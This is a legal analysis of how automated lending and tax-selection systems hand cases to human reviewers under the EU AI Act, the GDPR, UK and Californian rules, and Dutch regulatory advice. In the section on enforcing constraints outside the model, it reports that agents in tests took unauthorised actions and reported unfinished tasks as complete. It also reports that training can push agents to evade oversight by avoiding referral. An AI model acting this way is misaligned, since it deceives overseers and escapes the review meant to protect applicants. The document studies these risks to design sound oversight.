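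Suppose the vendor assessed the lender's software at thresholds from 0.85 to 0.95 and documented the error rates across that range. If an employee moves the threshold from 0.90 to 0.86, that is not a substantial modification, because the vendor planned for it. The same is true if the software makes the change by a method the vendor documented. It makes little difference whether software that adjusts its threshold to the length of a queue "continues to learn", which is debatable, because the vendor foresaw the change either way.

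A move to 0.80 is outside the plan, so it matters whether the move affects compliance. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 referred applications have confidences between 0.80 and 0.90, averaging 0.85. Their answers now go out without human review, and if the scores are accurate, about 75 of them are wrong. These are in addition to the roughly 270 errors among the original 9,000. Reviewers would have caught some of the 75, but would also have made mistakes of their own.

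These extra errors alone do not show that the system has stopped complying with Article 14, because compliance depends largely on what the vendor relied on in its assessment. If the vendor named referral below 0.90 as the measure that kept wrong decisions to an acceptable level, the lender has removed half of that measure, and compliance is hard to defend. If the vendor relied mainly on regular sampling and a power to reopen decisions, the threshold looks more like an ordinary setting. A well-written assessment would make clear in advance which case applies.

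Official guidance does not yet say whether moving the lender's threshold is a substantial modification, and the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject in June 2026. CERRE discusses a retailer whose personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. It treats the case as ambiguous because the risks may shift although nobody has altered the code or the training data. The paper lists changes to safety thresholds and to human oversight arrangements among those that can affect compliance, and moving the lender's threshold is both kinds of change. Recital 128 favours a strict view because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, whereas Article 3(23) requires an actual effect.

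A higher threshold can also cause problems. If the lender raises it to 0.97 and the queue grows from 1,000 files to 1,800 with the same staff, each reviewer has little more than half the time per file. More applicants get a human reviewer, but that reviewer may not have time to read the application properly.

The worst case is software that moves its own threshold below the range the vendor planned. CERRE notes that changes from continued learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so the protection for planned changes no longer applies once the threshold leaves that range. It is also unclear who is responsible, because the Act places the duties on whoever makes a substantial modification, and here no person made one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.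 For a threshold, at least, there is a simple fix, which is to set a floor of 0.85 in separate code so that the software stays within the planned range.

The vendor both writes the range of thresholds and assesses it, and CERRE observes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that first assessment. A vendor could declare a range from 0.5 to 1 to cover every possible setting, but it would then have to show that the system met Article 14 even at 0.5. At that threshold the lender's system never refers anybody, because its confidence in its preferred answer cannot fall below one half.

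### Oversight in advance

A plan for changing a trigger later is useful only if somebody has a good reason to change it. Baum and colleagues offer a theory of how such reasons should arise. They start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans a task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. The more the machine does alone, the less anyone can monitor it without losing the benefit of automation. The supervisor's work therefore has to shift to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

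The person who delegates, called the principal, writes an agenda that states the purposes of the work and their order of priority, and sets limits on the actions, tools and data the agent may use. The agenda also records considerations, such as values and professional commitments, for cases the rules leave open, and lists the triggers for handing a case back to the principal. These triggers can include uncertainty, novelty, high stakes and signs of drift over many actions. The principal inspects the agent's work and revises the agenda at several intervals, from a quick look at the end of a working period to a longer review of patterns.

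At the lender, the drift triggers would be the most valuable addition. Low confidence, large sums and unusual inputs are features of a single application, so triggers based on them would not reliably catch the 45 applicants with the misread payslips. A trigger that fires when refusals double among one firm's employees might catch them within days. The system would still cause its own review, but through a measure that a person designed after thinking about how the system fails.

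Inspection is essential to the theory because no list of triggers will be complete. In one of its examples, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents. It has a decent reason each time, since the person asked and the manuscript is relevant, but together the messages spread confidential work far more widely than the research leader would allow. She may never have written a rule about this, and she discovers that she needs one by looking at all the messages together.

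Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the design of the system:

- **Articulability.** The principal must be able to express the agenda as reasons that can have exceptions and can outweigh one another. A closed list of rules is not enough.
- **Inspectability.** The system must keep enough information for her to compare a series of actions with the agenda, and in a form she can manage. A million machine-readable justifications that no human can read would fail.
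- **Modifiability.** Her revisions must reach the running system reliably and in time for the next inspection, without a full retraining.

The lender's triggers fare very differently on these requirements than they did under Recital 73. A threshold of 0.9 is easy to change, but it contains no reasons. The written instruction constrains the system only weakly and is hard to inspect, but it is the only one of the four triggers that can express a point such as "irregular income is not in itself a reason to refuse". A lender that cares about such points will want some written guidance in its system, along with a firmer constraint.

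### Does the theory fit Article 14?

Baum and colleagues claim that it does, and match their three requirements to four of the five abilities in Article 14(4). Articulability, for example, helps people to interpret the system's output. They match no requirement to the fifth ability, awareness of automation bias. This gap matters because somebody who has inspected an agent's records for a year and found little wrong is likely to stop looking closely.

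Article 14(3) poses a further difficulty because it requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before the sale, whereas in this theory the deployer normally writes the agenda afterwards. The paper proposes that the provider build a system that can accept an agenda, and that the deployer write and maintain the agenda under Article 26. This can satisfy Article 14(3) if the provider's instructions describe writing and reviewing an agenda as a measure for the deployer to carry out, preferably with default triggers and a range for each. A provider that supplied only a blank form headed "escalation conditions" would have identified hardly any measures.

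Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could be a substantial modification and turn the deployer into a provider. If every revision had that effect, the Act would penalise a lender for acting on what it found in its inspections, and the easiest course would be to leave a bad threshold alone. Planned ranges are the obvious solution, at least for numerical triggers.

The theory is also limited to one principal overseeing one or more agents. According to the paper, its account of responsibility would need further work before it could apply to a principal that is an institution. A bank that wanted to use the theory would therefore have to name a person as the principal whose agenda is at issue.

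The paper responds to the objection that written agendas and inspection records create an illusion of control. It accepts that a company could turn them into a ritual that satisfies an auditor, but argues that an agenda made of reasons is easier to distinguish from a form filled in for compliance, as is an inspection of whole patterns of action from mere record-keeping. The principal also has to answer for harm that falls within her role even if she was not at fault, so good records do not excuse her. The paper acknowledges that these features make the illusion possible to detect but do not prevent it.

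The reply is partly right, but detection depends on someone wanting to look. An outside auditor could start by checking whether the lender has ever changed a trigger. If it hasn't after 24 monthly reviews, either the first settings were very good or nobody has been using the reviews.

Baum and colleagues do not think that today's AI agents meet their three requirements in any demanding sense. They conclude that a high-risk agent should not be deployed yet if it cannot be overseen effectively without this kind of oversight. They do not go as far as calling such a deployment a breach of Article 14, because the measures required under Article 14(3) depend on each system's risk, autonomy and context. The lender's original software is easier to oversee than an agent because it produces one type of decision, with a score for each, and staff can fairly easily compare a month of those decisions with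 a written policy.

### Putting the constraint outside the model

An agenda works only to the extent that the system follows it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues for enforcing the limits on an agent outside the generative model, in software that the model cannot alter. Instructions alone do not guarantee behaviour. Baum and colleagues note that, in tests, deployed agents have taken unauthorised actions and reported unfinished tasks as complete.

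*AI Agents Under EU Law* also warns that reinforcement learning, a method of training that rewards a system for its results, creates a risk that agents evade oversight. This could happen at the lender if training rewards an agent for every application it completes but not for referrals. Training would then make behaviour that avoids referral more common, even if the agent has no plan to escape supervision, and the instruction to ask when unsure would compete with everything else the model has learned.

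The two papers disagree less than this contrast suggests. Baum and colleagues also assign uncertainty thresholds, tripwires and hand-offs to what they call external containment, safeguards around the agent rather than inside it. They add that an agenda which no mechanism can make effective is only a statement of intent. But they give more weight to training an agent to respond to reasons, and that training is needed. External code can put a €40,000 loan on hold because the sum is a number in a field, but it cannot detect that an applicant's explanation of a gap in employment is odd.

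The lender could therefore combine them. Separate code would hold every loan above €30,000, every score below the threshold and a random sample of the rest. The model, following its written instruction, could send further files to staff but could not release any that the code had selected, so its judgement could only add to human review. The main remaining risk from the model's judgement is that it refers too many files for staff to handle, so the lender would also have to monitor the number of extra referrals.

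This arrangement also gives the vendor something definite to identify under Article 14(3). Before the sale, the vendor can specify the code, its settings and the size of the sample. The model's own requests for help are then additional, and compliance does not depend on them. If the vendor does rely on those requests to show compliance, it needs evidence of how often the model asks for help when it should.

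### The draft European standard

Technical standards should eventually set out how vendors should specify such measures. The drafters have divided prEN 18229-1, which the European Parliament's timeline still lists as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft now covers only logging (CEN, *AI trustworthiness framework*), and transparency has moved to a second part (CEN/CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*). Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which Germany's standards body published on 7 August 2026 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and opened to public comment until 7 October.

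In the oversight draft's headings, DIN lists "alert-triggered intervention measures" as one of three categories, beside retrospective review and continuous monitoring. This is promising for anyone who relies on triggers, but it is unclear from the list whether a provider may ever use them without the other two. Other headings cover overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and cases in which a person could not technically intervene in real time. Another covers limits to the residual risk where the deployer has to implement a measure, which matters to any vendor that wants to leave the whole referral process to its customers. For remote biometric identification, the draft has a clause on technically preventing the release of unreviewed results, so in that one area the standard would put the constraint in the software and not merely in the instructions.

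CEN's draft logging standard requires systems to be able to record events that help identify a possible substantial modification, and a threshold that moves outside its planned range is an obvious candidate. The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and the standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before Article 14 starts to apply to credit scoring. Vendors will get a presumption of compliance only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal. Until then, they have to justify their triggers from the text of the Act.

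## Referred and unreferred cases under rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to each decision separately, so the lender needs a legal ground for every one of the 9,000 applications it leaves to software, however well staff handle the other 1,000. British and Californian rules are more lenient about unreferred cases, but they also depend on whether a person took a real part in deciding the particular applicant's case.

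### The test, the exceptions and the safeguards

Article 22(1), reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) divides this into four conditions: there must be (1) a decision (2) based solely on (3) automated data processing, (4) with legal or similarly significant effects.

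A loan refused at a confidence of 0.96 meets all four conditions. Only the software took part in the refusal, and the law firm TLT points out that the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. For a referred loan, only the "solely" condition is in serious doubt.

The authorities read the restriction as applying whether or not an applicant objects, although the word "right" might suggest that it starts only with an objection. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, writing in Jotwell, notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, treats the paragraph as a default prohibition. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since agreed, holding that the prohibition applies even if no individual invokes it, according to the law firm Bristows in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

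A controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, may take such a decision only if one of three exceptions applies:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the controller and the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must at least offer human intervention and let applicants give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. Under any of the exceptions, the decision generally cannot be based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The lender must also tell applicants that it decides automatically and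 give them meaningful information about the logic.

Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a person takes a meaningful part before it is made. But if an applicant obtains a human review only after a refusal, the refusal was still solely automated, and the lender needed an exception to Article 22 when it sent the refusal letter.

### Decisions made in stages

Article 22 is easiest to apply when one person or one machine takes one decision. Lending seldom works like that. Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) identifies five difficulties with decisions that pass through several stages, some manual and some automated. The lender could run into every one of them:

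- **Selective automation.** A process may contain enough human input in general and still leave some people with none.
- **Locating the decision.** It could be the score, the comparison with the threshold, or the letter that goes out.
- **Potential or realised effects.** The law might look at what a decision could do to someone or only at what it did.
- **Foreclosure.** An early automated stage can rule out an outcome before any person is involved. If the software caps an offer at €5,000, a reviewer who can only accept or refuse that offer cannot grant the €12,000 the applicant wanted.
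- **Attention to the last step.** A reviewer may decide freely at the end, but from a file whose contents and risk category an earlier system selected.

Self-triggered review is selective automation by design. The lender might argue that its lending as a whole involves people, because they wrote the credit policy, chose the threshold and decide a tenth of the applications. On that view, "solely" describes the whole process, which is not solely automated because it includes two human reviewers.

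The wording of Article 22(1) counts against treating human involvement anywhere in the process as enough. It concerns a decision with effects on "him or her", and nobody considered the applicant whom the software refused at 0.96. The reviewer's careful work on another applicant's file had no influence on that refusal. If involvement anywhere were enough, the lender could refer only ten of its 10,000 applications, instead of 1,000, and take the other 9,990 out of Article 22. Hildebrandt also concludes from the article that human input at the level of the whole group can leave a subset unprotected.

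Binns and Veale are less confident, and expect courts and regulators to struggle to interpret the law clearly, fairly and consistently in many realistic settings. That seems right for foreclosure and the earlier stages, since almost every human decision now depends on some software used earlier in the process. Selective automation is the simplest of the five, at least when no human sees the unreferred file, but it becomes harder if a person glances at it.

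Suppose the lender holds each day's unreferred decisions overnight so that an officer can stop any of them. With 20 working days in the month, she receives 450 a day. If she has an hour to review them, she can spend eight seconds on each. Her veto over all 450 may be useful oversight of the system, but it would be difficult to argue that she took part in each decision. If she instead picks 20 files and reads them properly, probably only those 20 decisions have meaningful human involvement.

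Compliance with the AI Act would not change this result. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met the Act's duties on automation bias and competent overseers.

### A ground for each of the 9,000

The contract exception is the obvious one for a lender, but the difficulty is showing that automation is "necessary". In their 2018 guidelines, known as WP251, the EU's data protection regulators accept that the volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. But they hold that automation is not necessary if other effective and less intrusive means would achieve the same goal.

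The lender's review queue weakens its claim that automation is necessary, because it shows that people can decide loan applications and that the lender already employs people who do. But if two full-time reviewers handle the 1,000 referred files, the lender would need eighteen more to handle the other 9,000 at the same pace, and applicants would wait longer or pay more. It is not settled whether cost and speed make automation "necessary". With 10,000 applications a month, the lender has a weaker case than the employer in the guidelines, though its case would be stronger with 200,000.

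Explicit consent avoids the argument about necessity but has to be freely given, so an applicant who refuses it must have a real alternative. The natural alternative is a human decision that takes a few days longer. If 1,500 of the 10,000 applicants chose it, staff would decide those 1,500 cases however confident the software was, plus about 850 referred files among the remaining 8,500. The staff's queue would more than double, but 1,500 applicants would decide for themselves whether a human handled their case, instead of the software deciding it for them.

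Both exceptions create a timing problem specific to self-triggered review, because when someone applies, the lender does not know whether the software will refer the file. The lender therefore has to treat all 10,000 applications as if they might be decided automatically. It must first give notice and make any request for consent, and it must keep sensitive data out of the model unless one of the narrow conditions allows it. Applicants will learn little from a notice that the lender "may" decide automatically unless it also explains the referral rule.

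The safeguards also need staff, because some of the people the software refuses will ask for human intervention. Their files by definition have high confidence scores, so a reviewer who has spent months on doubtful files may be tempted to treat them as clear cases. That would defeat the purpose of the right to human intervention, because the 45 applicants with the misread payslips would be among those asking.

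People in the referred group are not always better off. An applicant refused by a reviewer has no right under Article 22(3) to contest the refusal or to see another person, on the assumption that a person has already considered the case. If the reviewer merely confirmed the outcome the software suggested, and the lender wrongly records the refusal as a human decision, the applicant gets neither a real human decision nor the safeguards required in its absence.

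### The SCHUFA judgment

Much therefore depends on where the decision is made, which was the issue in the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to meet their payment commitments. A lender refused OQ, a consumer, a loan on the basis of such a score. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain how it had produced the score and to erase data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender was free to use the score as it chose.

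OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse without success and then sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA's score would then be treated as preparation, although it practically determined the result. OQ would have had no claim under Article 22 against SCHUFA, which understood the score, and the bank could not have explained it.

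As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, a score is less clearly a decision than a loan refusal is, and the CJEU treated the score as a decision by relying on the national court's description of what lenders do. The same SCHUFA score could therefore be a decision if the bank buying it always follows it, but only information if the bank weighs it carefully. The CJEU then returned the case to the Wiesbaden court to determine whether a German exemption permitted this kind of scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

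At the lender, the estimate p and the confidence score together determine the outcome of an unreferred application. The lender might argue that both are preparation and that the real decision was the committee's choice of 0.9. This defence is weak under SCHUFA, because the court looked for the step that effectively determined the outcome for one person, and the committee chose 0.9 without knowing of the applicant.

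In SCHUFA, the court ruled on a prediction about a person's future payments. It did not expressly rule that a confidence score, which estimates the software's own reliability, is a decision. This hardly matters for the 9,000, because the automated sequence ends in an approval or refusal, which is plainly a decision. The Dutch data protection authority gave advice in 2024 on the separate question of whether a score that sends a file to staff is also a decision.

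The judgment may matter more to the vendor. The lender remains responsible as controller if the vendor only runs the software on the lender's instructions. But a vendor that builds its own database of applicants and sells scores to twenty lenders starts to resemble SCHUFA, and each lender whose software acts automatically on a score draws on that score as strongly as possible.

The CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA also applies to referred cases, because a reviewer who almost always adopts the software's leaning behaves like the banks that bought SCHUFA's scores. The court set no percentage, but the lender can make a rough check by comparing how often reviewers agree with the leaning to how often it is right. If the leaning is right in only about 70% of referred files, as in the earlier example, reviewers who agree with it in 980 of the 1,000 are very probably deferring to it, unless the software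 is much better than its scores suggest. The lender could find out by having a second reviewer decide 100 of those files with the leaning hidden.

### Automatic approvals and referred refusals

Some lenders would prefer a different rule, under which the software can approve applicants on its own but must refer all others to staff. If it would approve 6,500 of the 10,000 applicants, those contracts go out at once and staff decide the other 3,500 cases. This takes far more staff time than a queue of 1,000, but a human considers every application before it is refused.

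Binns and Veale's third difficulty is whether Article 22 still applies to the approvals. If only actual effects count, one could argue that it does not, because the applicants who got their loans suffered nothing that the provision is meant to prevent. If potential effects count, every application for credit is significant, and the lender needs an exception for the 6,500 approvals as well.

There is some support for looking at a decision's effect on the actual person. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, concludes in *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?* that the same kind of automated ban from an online service may be significant for one user but not for another, for example because only one of them loses money. Article 22(1) also refers to a decision that "produces" effects, not one that might produce them.

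But the other reading is better as a general rule. WP251 refers to a decision's potential to significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices. A controller also has to know beforehand whether the prohibition applies, because it must inform people when it collects their data and have its legal ground ready before the software runs. It cannot know this if the answer depends on the outcome. The regulator's point about different users is compatible with this reading, because a trader already depends more on an online account before any ban.

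There is less room for dispute about loans, because an approval leads to a contract with a duty to repay, which is a legal effect even if the applicant welcomes it. An approval can also be harmful. An applicant the software approves for a €15,000 loan they cannot afford may be worse off than one it refuses. An employer whose software invites the strongest candidates to an interview and leaves the rest to staff has a better argument that the automatic outcomes fall outside Article 22, because an invitation does not bind anyone.

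Even on the stricter reading, the lender gains from this arrangement. It still needs a legal ground for the 6,500 approvals, but few of those applicants will want to contest them. The legal risk moves to the 3,500 files marked as refusals. The reviewer sees only these files, so she may lose her sense of what an ordinary good application looks like. If she confirms nearly all of the refusals, the lender is back to automated refusals, even though a person signs the letters.

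### When a reviewer's part counts

The authorities agree that a signature is not enough. One reviewer might see the applicant's name, the software's recommendation ("approve, 0.70") and a button. She has two minutes per file, and company policy requires her manager's consent to depart from the recommendation. Her colleague has fifteen minutes, sees the payslips and bank statements, can telephone the applicant and may decide either way.

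WP251 would not count the first reviewer's role as human involvement. Under the guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating such involvement, for example by having someone routinely apply automated results without any actual influence on them. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The first reviewer has little authority and almost no data. Her colleague appears to have the authority and the data, though competence would still depend on her training.

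The guidelines concentrate on the reviewer herself. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention also considers her working conditions. It covers people, technology and design, process, and governance, and warns that time pressure or an unclear interface can affect the result. It therefore catches a case that the guidelines might miss, in which a well-trained reviewer with full authority and a complete file contributes little because the screen prominently displays the system's leaning and her manager measures her by files per hour.

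Britain adopted its own wording in June 2025 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect for automated decisions on 5 February 2026. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which examines interventions that apply to only some of a system's predictions, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The phrase "in the taking of the decision" ties the involvement to the individual decision, which leaves little room to argue that two reviewers make a whole process human. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. This could complicate the test for referred loans, because the software has profiled every applicant before the reviewer opens the file.

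The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets the Secretary of State specify by regulation what counts. *Unequal Uncertainty* reports criticism that the new framework is ambiguous and gives organisations an incentive to add token humans.

The regulator's guidance is not fully up to date. *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, a page of the Information Commissioner's Office, carries a notice that all the Act's data protection provisions are in force, but the text below it still describes the old Article 22. The office's guidance on AI and data protection also predates the change, though its requirements for reviewers are still a sensible guide to "meaningful". Under that guidance, reviewers should have real influence and the authority to go against the recommendation, and should weigh it with other factors instead of applying it routinely.

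California's privacy agency has written the most precise test, in regulations on automated decision-making technology. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if that person:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
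- reviews and analyses the output together with any other information relevant to the decision;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The first reviewer fails at least the second and third conditions. A reviewer who has the whole file and full authority but mistakes the 0.70 for the applicant's chance of repaying may pass under a loose reading of WP251. She fails in California, however, because she cannot interpret the output.

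These regulations would often not apply to a California bank anyway, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. That information includes most of what a consumer puts in a loan application. The test is therefore likely to matter more to employers and landlords who use software to select people.

The three systems differ more in how they treat unreferred cases than in what they expect of a reviewer.

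| Law | What an unreferred significant decision needs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | One of the three exceptions, with safeguards | In application since May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No special exception unless it uses sensitive data; information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest | In force since 5 February 2026 |
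| California's regulations | A notice beforehand, access to an explanation, and a right to opt out, which a business can often replace with an appeal to a human | In effect since 1 January 2026; businesses must comply with these duties from 1 January 2027 |

In Britain, a lender therefore no longer has to show that automating the 9,000 is necessary, but it has to make the safeguards work for every one of them. A lender so gains less by passing off a weak review as human involvement, though one that isn't caught still avoids providing the safeguards.

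None of these tests sets a minimum time per file or a minimum rate of disagreement. That is probably wise, because a reviewer can rightly agree with good software most of the time, and a quota of reversals would lead to arbitrary ones. But it means a lender must choose its own evidence to prove that its review is "meaningful". The most persuasive evidence would come from the hidden-leaning comparison, or from planted errors like those Spain's AESIA recommends for test environments. A job description that gives the reviewer "full authority to override" is much weaker evidence, particularly if she has never used that authority.

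### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU is considering a change to Article 22 that would help lenders, but has not yet adopted it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. This package is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that postponed Article 14.

The Commission wanted Article 22 to state when a controller may take automated decisions, rather than a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in credit and employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

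Ministers' representatives in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, reversed half of this. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps Article 22 as a right and as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The compromise also keeps the easier reading of "necessary", in a recital. A further Council draft (2026), from May, contains the same clarification of "necessary" and retains the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

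The change to "necessary" matters most for the lender. At present, an applicant can point to the referral queue as proof that people can decide such loans. Under the proposed recital, that would no longer count against automation. The lender would still need an exception for each of the 9,000 and would still have to provide a person on request. The proposal also would not make a careless reviewer's part in the 1,000 any more meaningful.

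The proposed amendment is not yet law. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt one in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the amendment takes effect, the lender has to defend its 9,000 decisions under the present text, with "necessary" read in the stricter sense that WP251 gives it.

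## Whether the choice to refer a case is itself a regulated decision

When software refuses a loan with no human involvement, Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the refusal. But the software first chose not to send the file for human review. If that choice is also a decision under Article 22, the lender may have to justify its referrals as well as its refusals. On 10 October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) concluded in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* that choosing which tax returns an official checks is a decision under Article 22, but that the choice normally affects people too little for the article to forbid it.

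### How software sorts Dutch tax returns

The Dutch tax administration checks every income tax return against a set of selection rules. Software issues the assessment automatically unless the return triggers a rule, in which case the software sets the return aside and an official may examine it before the assessment goes out. This is self-triggered review, like the lender's, but it uses a list of rules instead of a confidence score.

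The finance ministry sent ten of the rules, as examples, to Pels Rijcken, the law firm that serves as State Advocate and advises the Dutch government. According to Pels Rijcken's *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), they select returns for features such as:

- a high total of deductions in relation to income;
- a first deduction of mortgage interest and other costs of an owner-occupied home;
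- medical expenses entered under many different headings;
- a tax credit for young disabled people, when the benefits records show no entitlement;
- earlier corrections, fines, payment behaviour, a post office box as address, or many people registered at one address.

The rules often flag more returns than staff can handle. The tax administration then runs another automatic selection, which takes account of the backlog and the available staff. Software can therefore assess a return even though a rule flagged it. The same would happen at the lender if 1,400 applications scored below 0.9 in a month when staff had time for 1,000, and software chose which 400 staff would not review.

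The Dutch benefits agency, which pays allowances for rent and childcare, also uses what it calls knock-out criteria. Some apply when the software cannot process a case, for example when two parents claim for the same child and the agency has no record that the parent at the other address shares the care. Another sends every allowance above a preset yearly amount to an official. If an application lacks an income figure, the software may simply send the applicant a letter asking for it.

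### Which triggers count as profiling

The ministry asked for advice because Dutch law treats decisions based on profiling differently from other automated decisions. The Dutch act that supplements the GDPR lifts the Article 22 prohibition for automated decisions necessary for a legal duty or a task in the public interest, unless they are based on profiling. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, especially to analyse or predict things such as their reliability or finances. If the automatic assessments were based on profiling, the tax administration would need a specific law to permit them, and it had none.

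Pels Rijcken considered eight of the ten rules to be profiling because each evaluates the taxpayer to predict their behaviour or reliability. Seven of them judge an individual by experience with a group. For instance, the software treats a first-time homeowner's return as doubtful because first-time homeowners often make mistakes. The eighth relies on the taxpayer's own past conduct, such as earlier corrections and fines. The other two rules only establish facts, by comparing a claim with a legal maximum or with official records. Using the whole set counts as profiling even if only a few of the rules profile, such as ten out of 1,000. The authority adds that the software also profiles the people it does not select. If it marks 1% of applications as risky, it has given the other 99% a low-risk profile.

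Some of the lender's triggers would count as profiling and others would not. The authority treats selection by amount as profiling if it is done because people who claim such amounts tend to present certain risks. Pels Rijcken did not regard the benefits agency's yearly limit as profiling, because the limit responds to the money at stake. The lender's €30,000 rule is therefore probably not profiling if the lender chose it to limit its losses, but it is profiling if the lender chose it because it believes that applicants for large loans misstate their income more often.

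The confidence trigger is harder to defend because the software calculates its confidence from p, which is an evaluation of the applicant's finances. A referral at 0.70 therefore almost certainly rests on profiling, although the lender could argue that confidence measures the software's own limits, much like the knock-out criterion for cases the agency's system cannot process.

### The State Advocate's advice

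Pels Rijcken gave its final advice on 12 March 2024, replacing a version from January. The firm treated the selection as a fully automated decision, whatever an official does afterwards, and then asked whether the decision affects people enough for Article 22 to apply.

The firm thought so. It said a court would probably find that the selection has legal effect because, although choosing between a manual and an automatic check does not itself change anyone's legal position, software may then set the tax, which does. The firm also expected a court to find that the selection significantly affects people in practice. An official who checks a return may ask for more information, which the taxpayer has a legal duty to provide. The check may also delay the assessment, uncover other irregularities, or lead to further checks in later years.

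The firm relied heavily on a 2023 judgment about Ola, a taxi platform. Ola scored each driver's probability of fraud and used the score only internally. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the score significantly affected the drivers, including those classed as "not suspicious", because Ola's further measures depended on it.

Pels Rijcken also set out reasonable arguments on the other side, that the tax administration may check anyone and that a check does not change what a person legally owes. It replied that selective use of a general power can still put people at a disadvantage, because an official is more likely to find errors in a return that the software has selected. The firm warned that no court had yet ruled on a comparable case.

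### The authority's advice

The authority agreed that selecting or not selecting a return is a decision based on profiling. It read "decision" to cover almost any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual, and saw the requirement of a legal or significant effect as the real limit in Article 22. It then examined the effects in three situations, relying on the ministry's description rather than its own investigation.

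If the software does not select a return, it sets the tax automatically, and that assessment has legal effect. But the assessment accepts the return as filed or uses facts the administration already holds, such as those from a bank or employer. Profiling was used only to decide that nobody would check the figures, and it did not influence the amount. The authority therefore treats non-selection as a decision without significant effect, and the assessment as a separate decision that is automated but not based on profiling. The Dutch exemption can then cover the assessment, and general administrative law supplies the safeguards that Article 22 requires.

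If an official checks a selected return, the resulting assessment normally falls outside Article 22 because a person took a meaningful part in it.

The third situation concerns the other effects of being selected. The authority does not consider extra questions, delay, a full examination of the return or even an audit of a self-employed person's books significant. Nor does it consider a higher chance that unfavourable errors come to light significant, since anyone who files a return should expect a check. Its view changes if the checks recur year after year, if the agency keeps the risk label for a long time or shares it with other bodies, or if selection alone leads to an unannounced home visit. A substantially higher chance of serious harm can itself be a significant effect.

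| Question | Pels Rijcken | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens |
|---|---|---|
| Is the selection a decision under Article 22? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it rest on profiling? | Yes, because most of the sample rules profile | Yes, because many of the rules profile |
| Does the later automatic assessment count among its effects? | Probably | No, it is a separate decision |
| Is an ordinary check a significant effect? | Probably, given what it can lead to | Normally not |
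| Does the selection need a specific law? | Probably | Not if the agency meets five conditions |

The main disagreement is over which later consequences of a selection count. Pels Rijcken counted everything the selection could lead to, and the Ola judgment supports that approach. But almost any sorting step can lead to something serious, so this approach could turn even routine ways of distributing work into prohibited decisions. The authority's approach is easier to apply, but it is sound only if the profile has no influence on the later decision.

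### Whether the separation would hold for a refused loan

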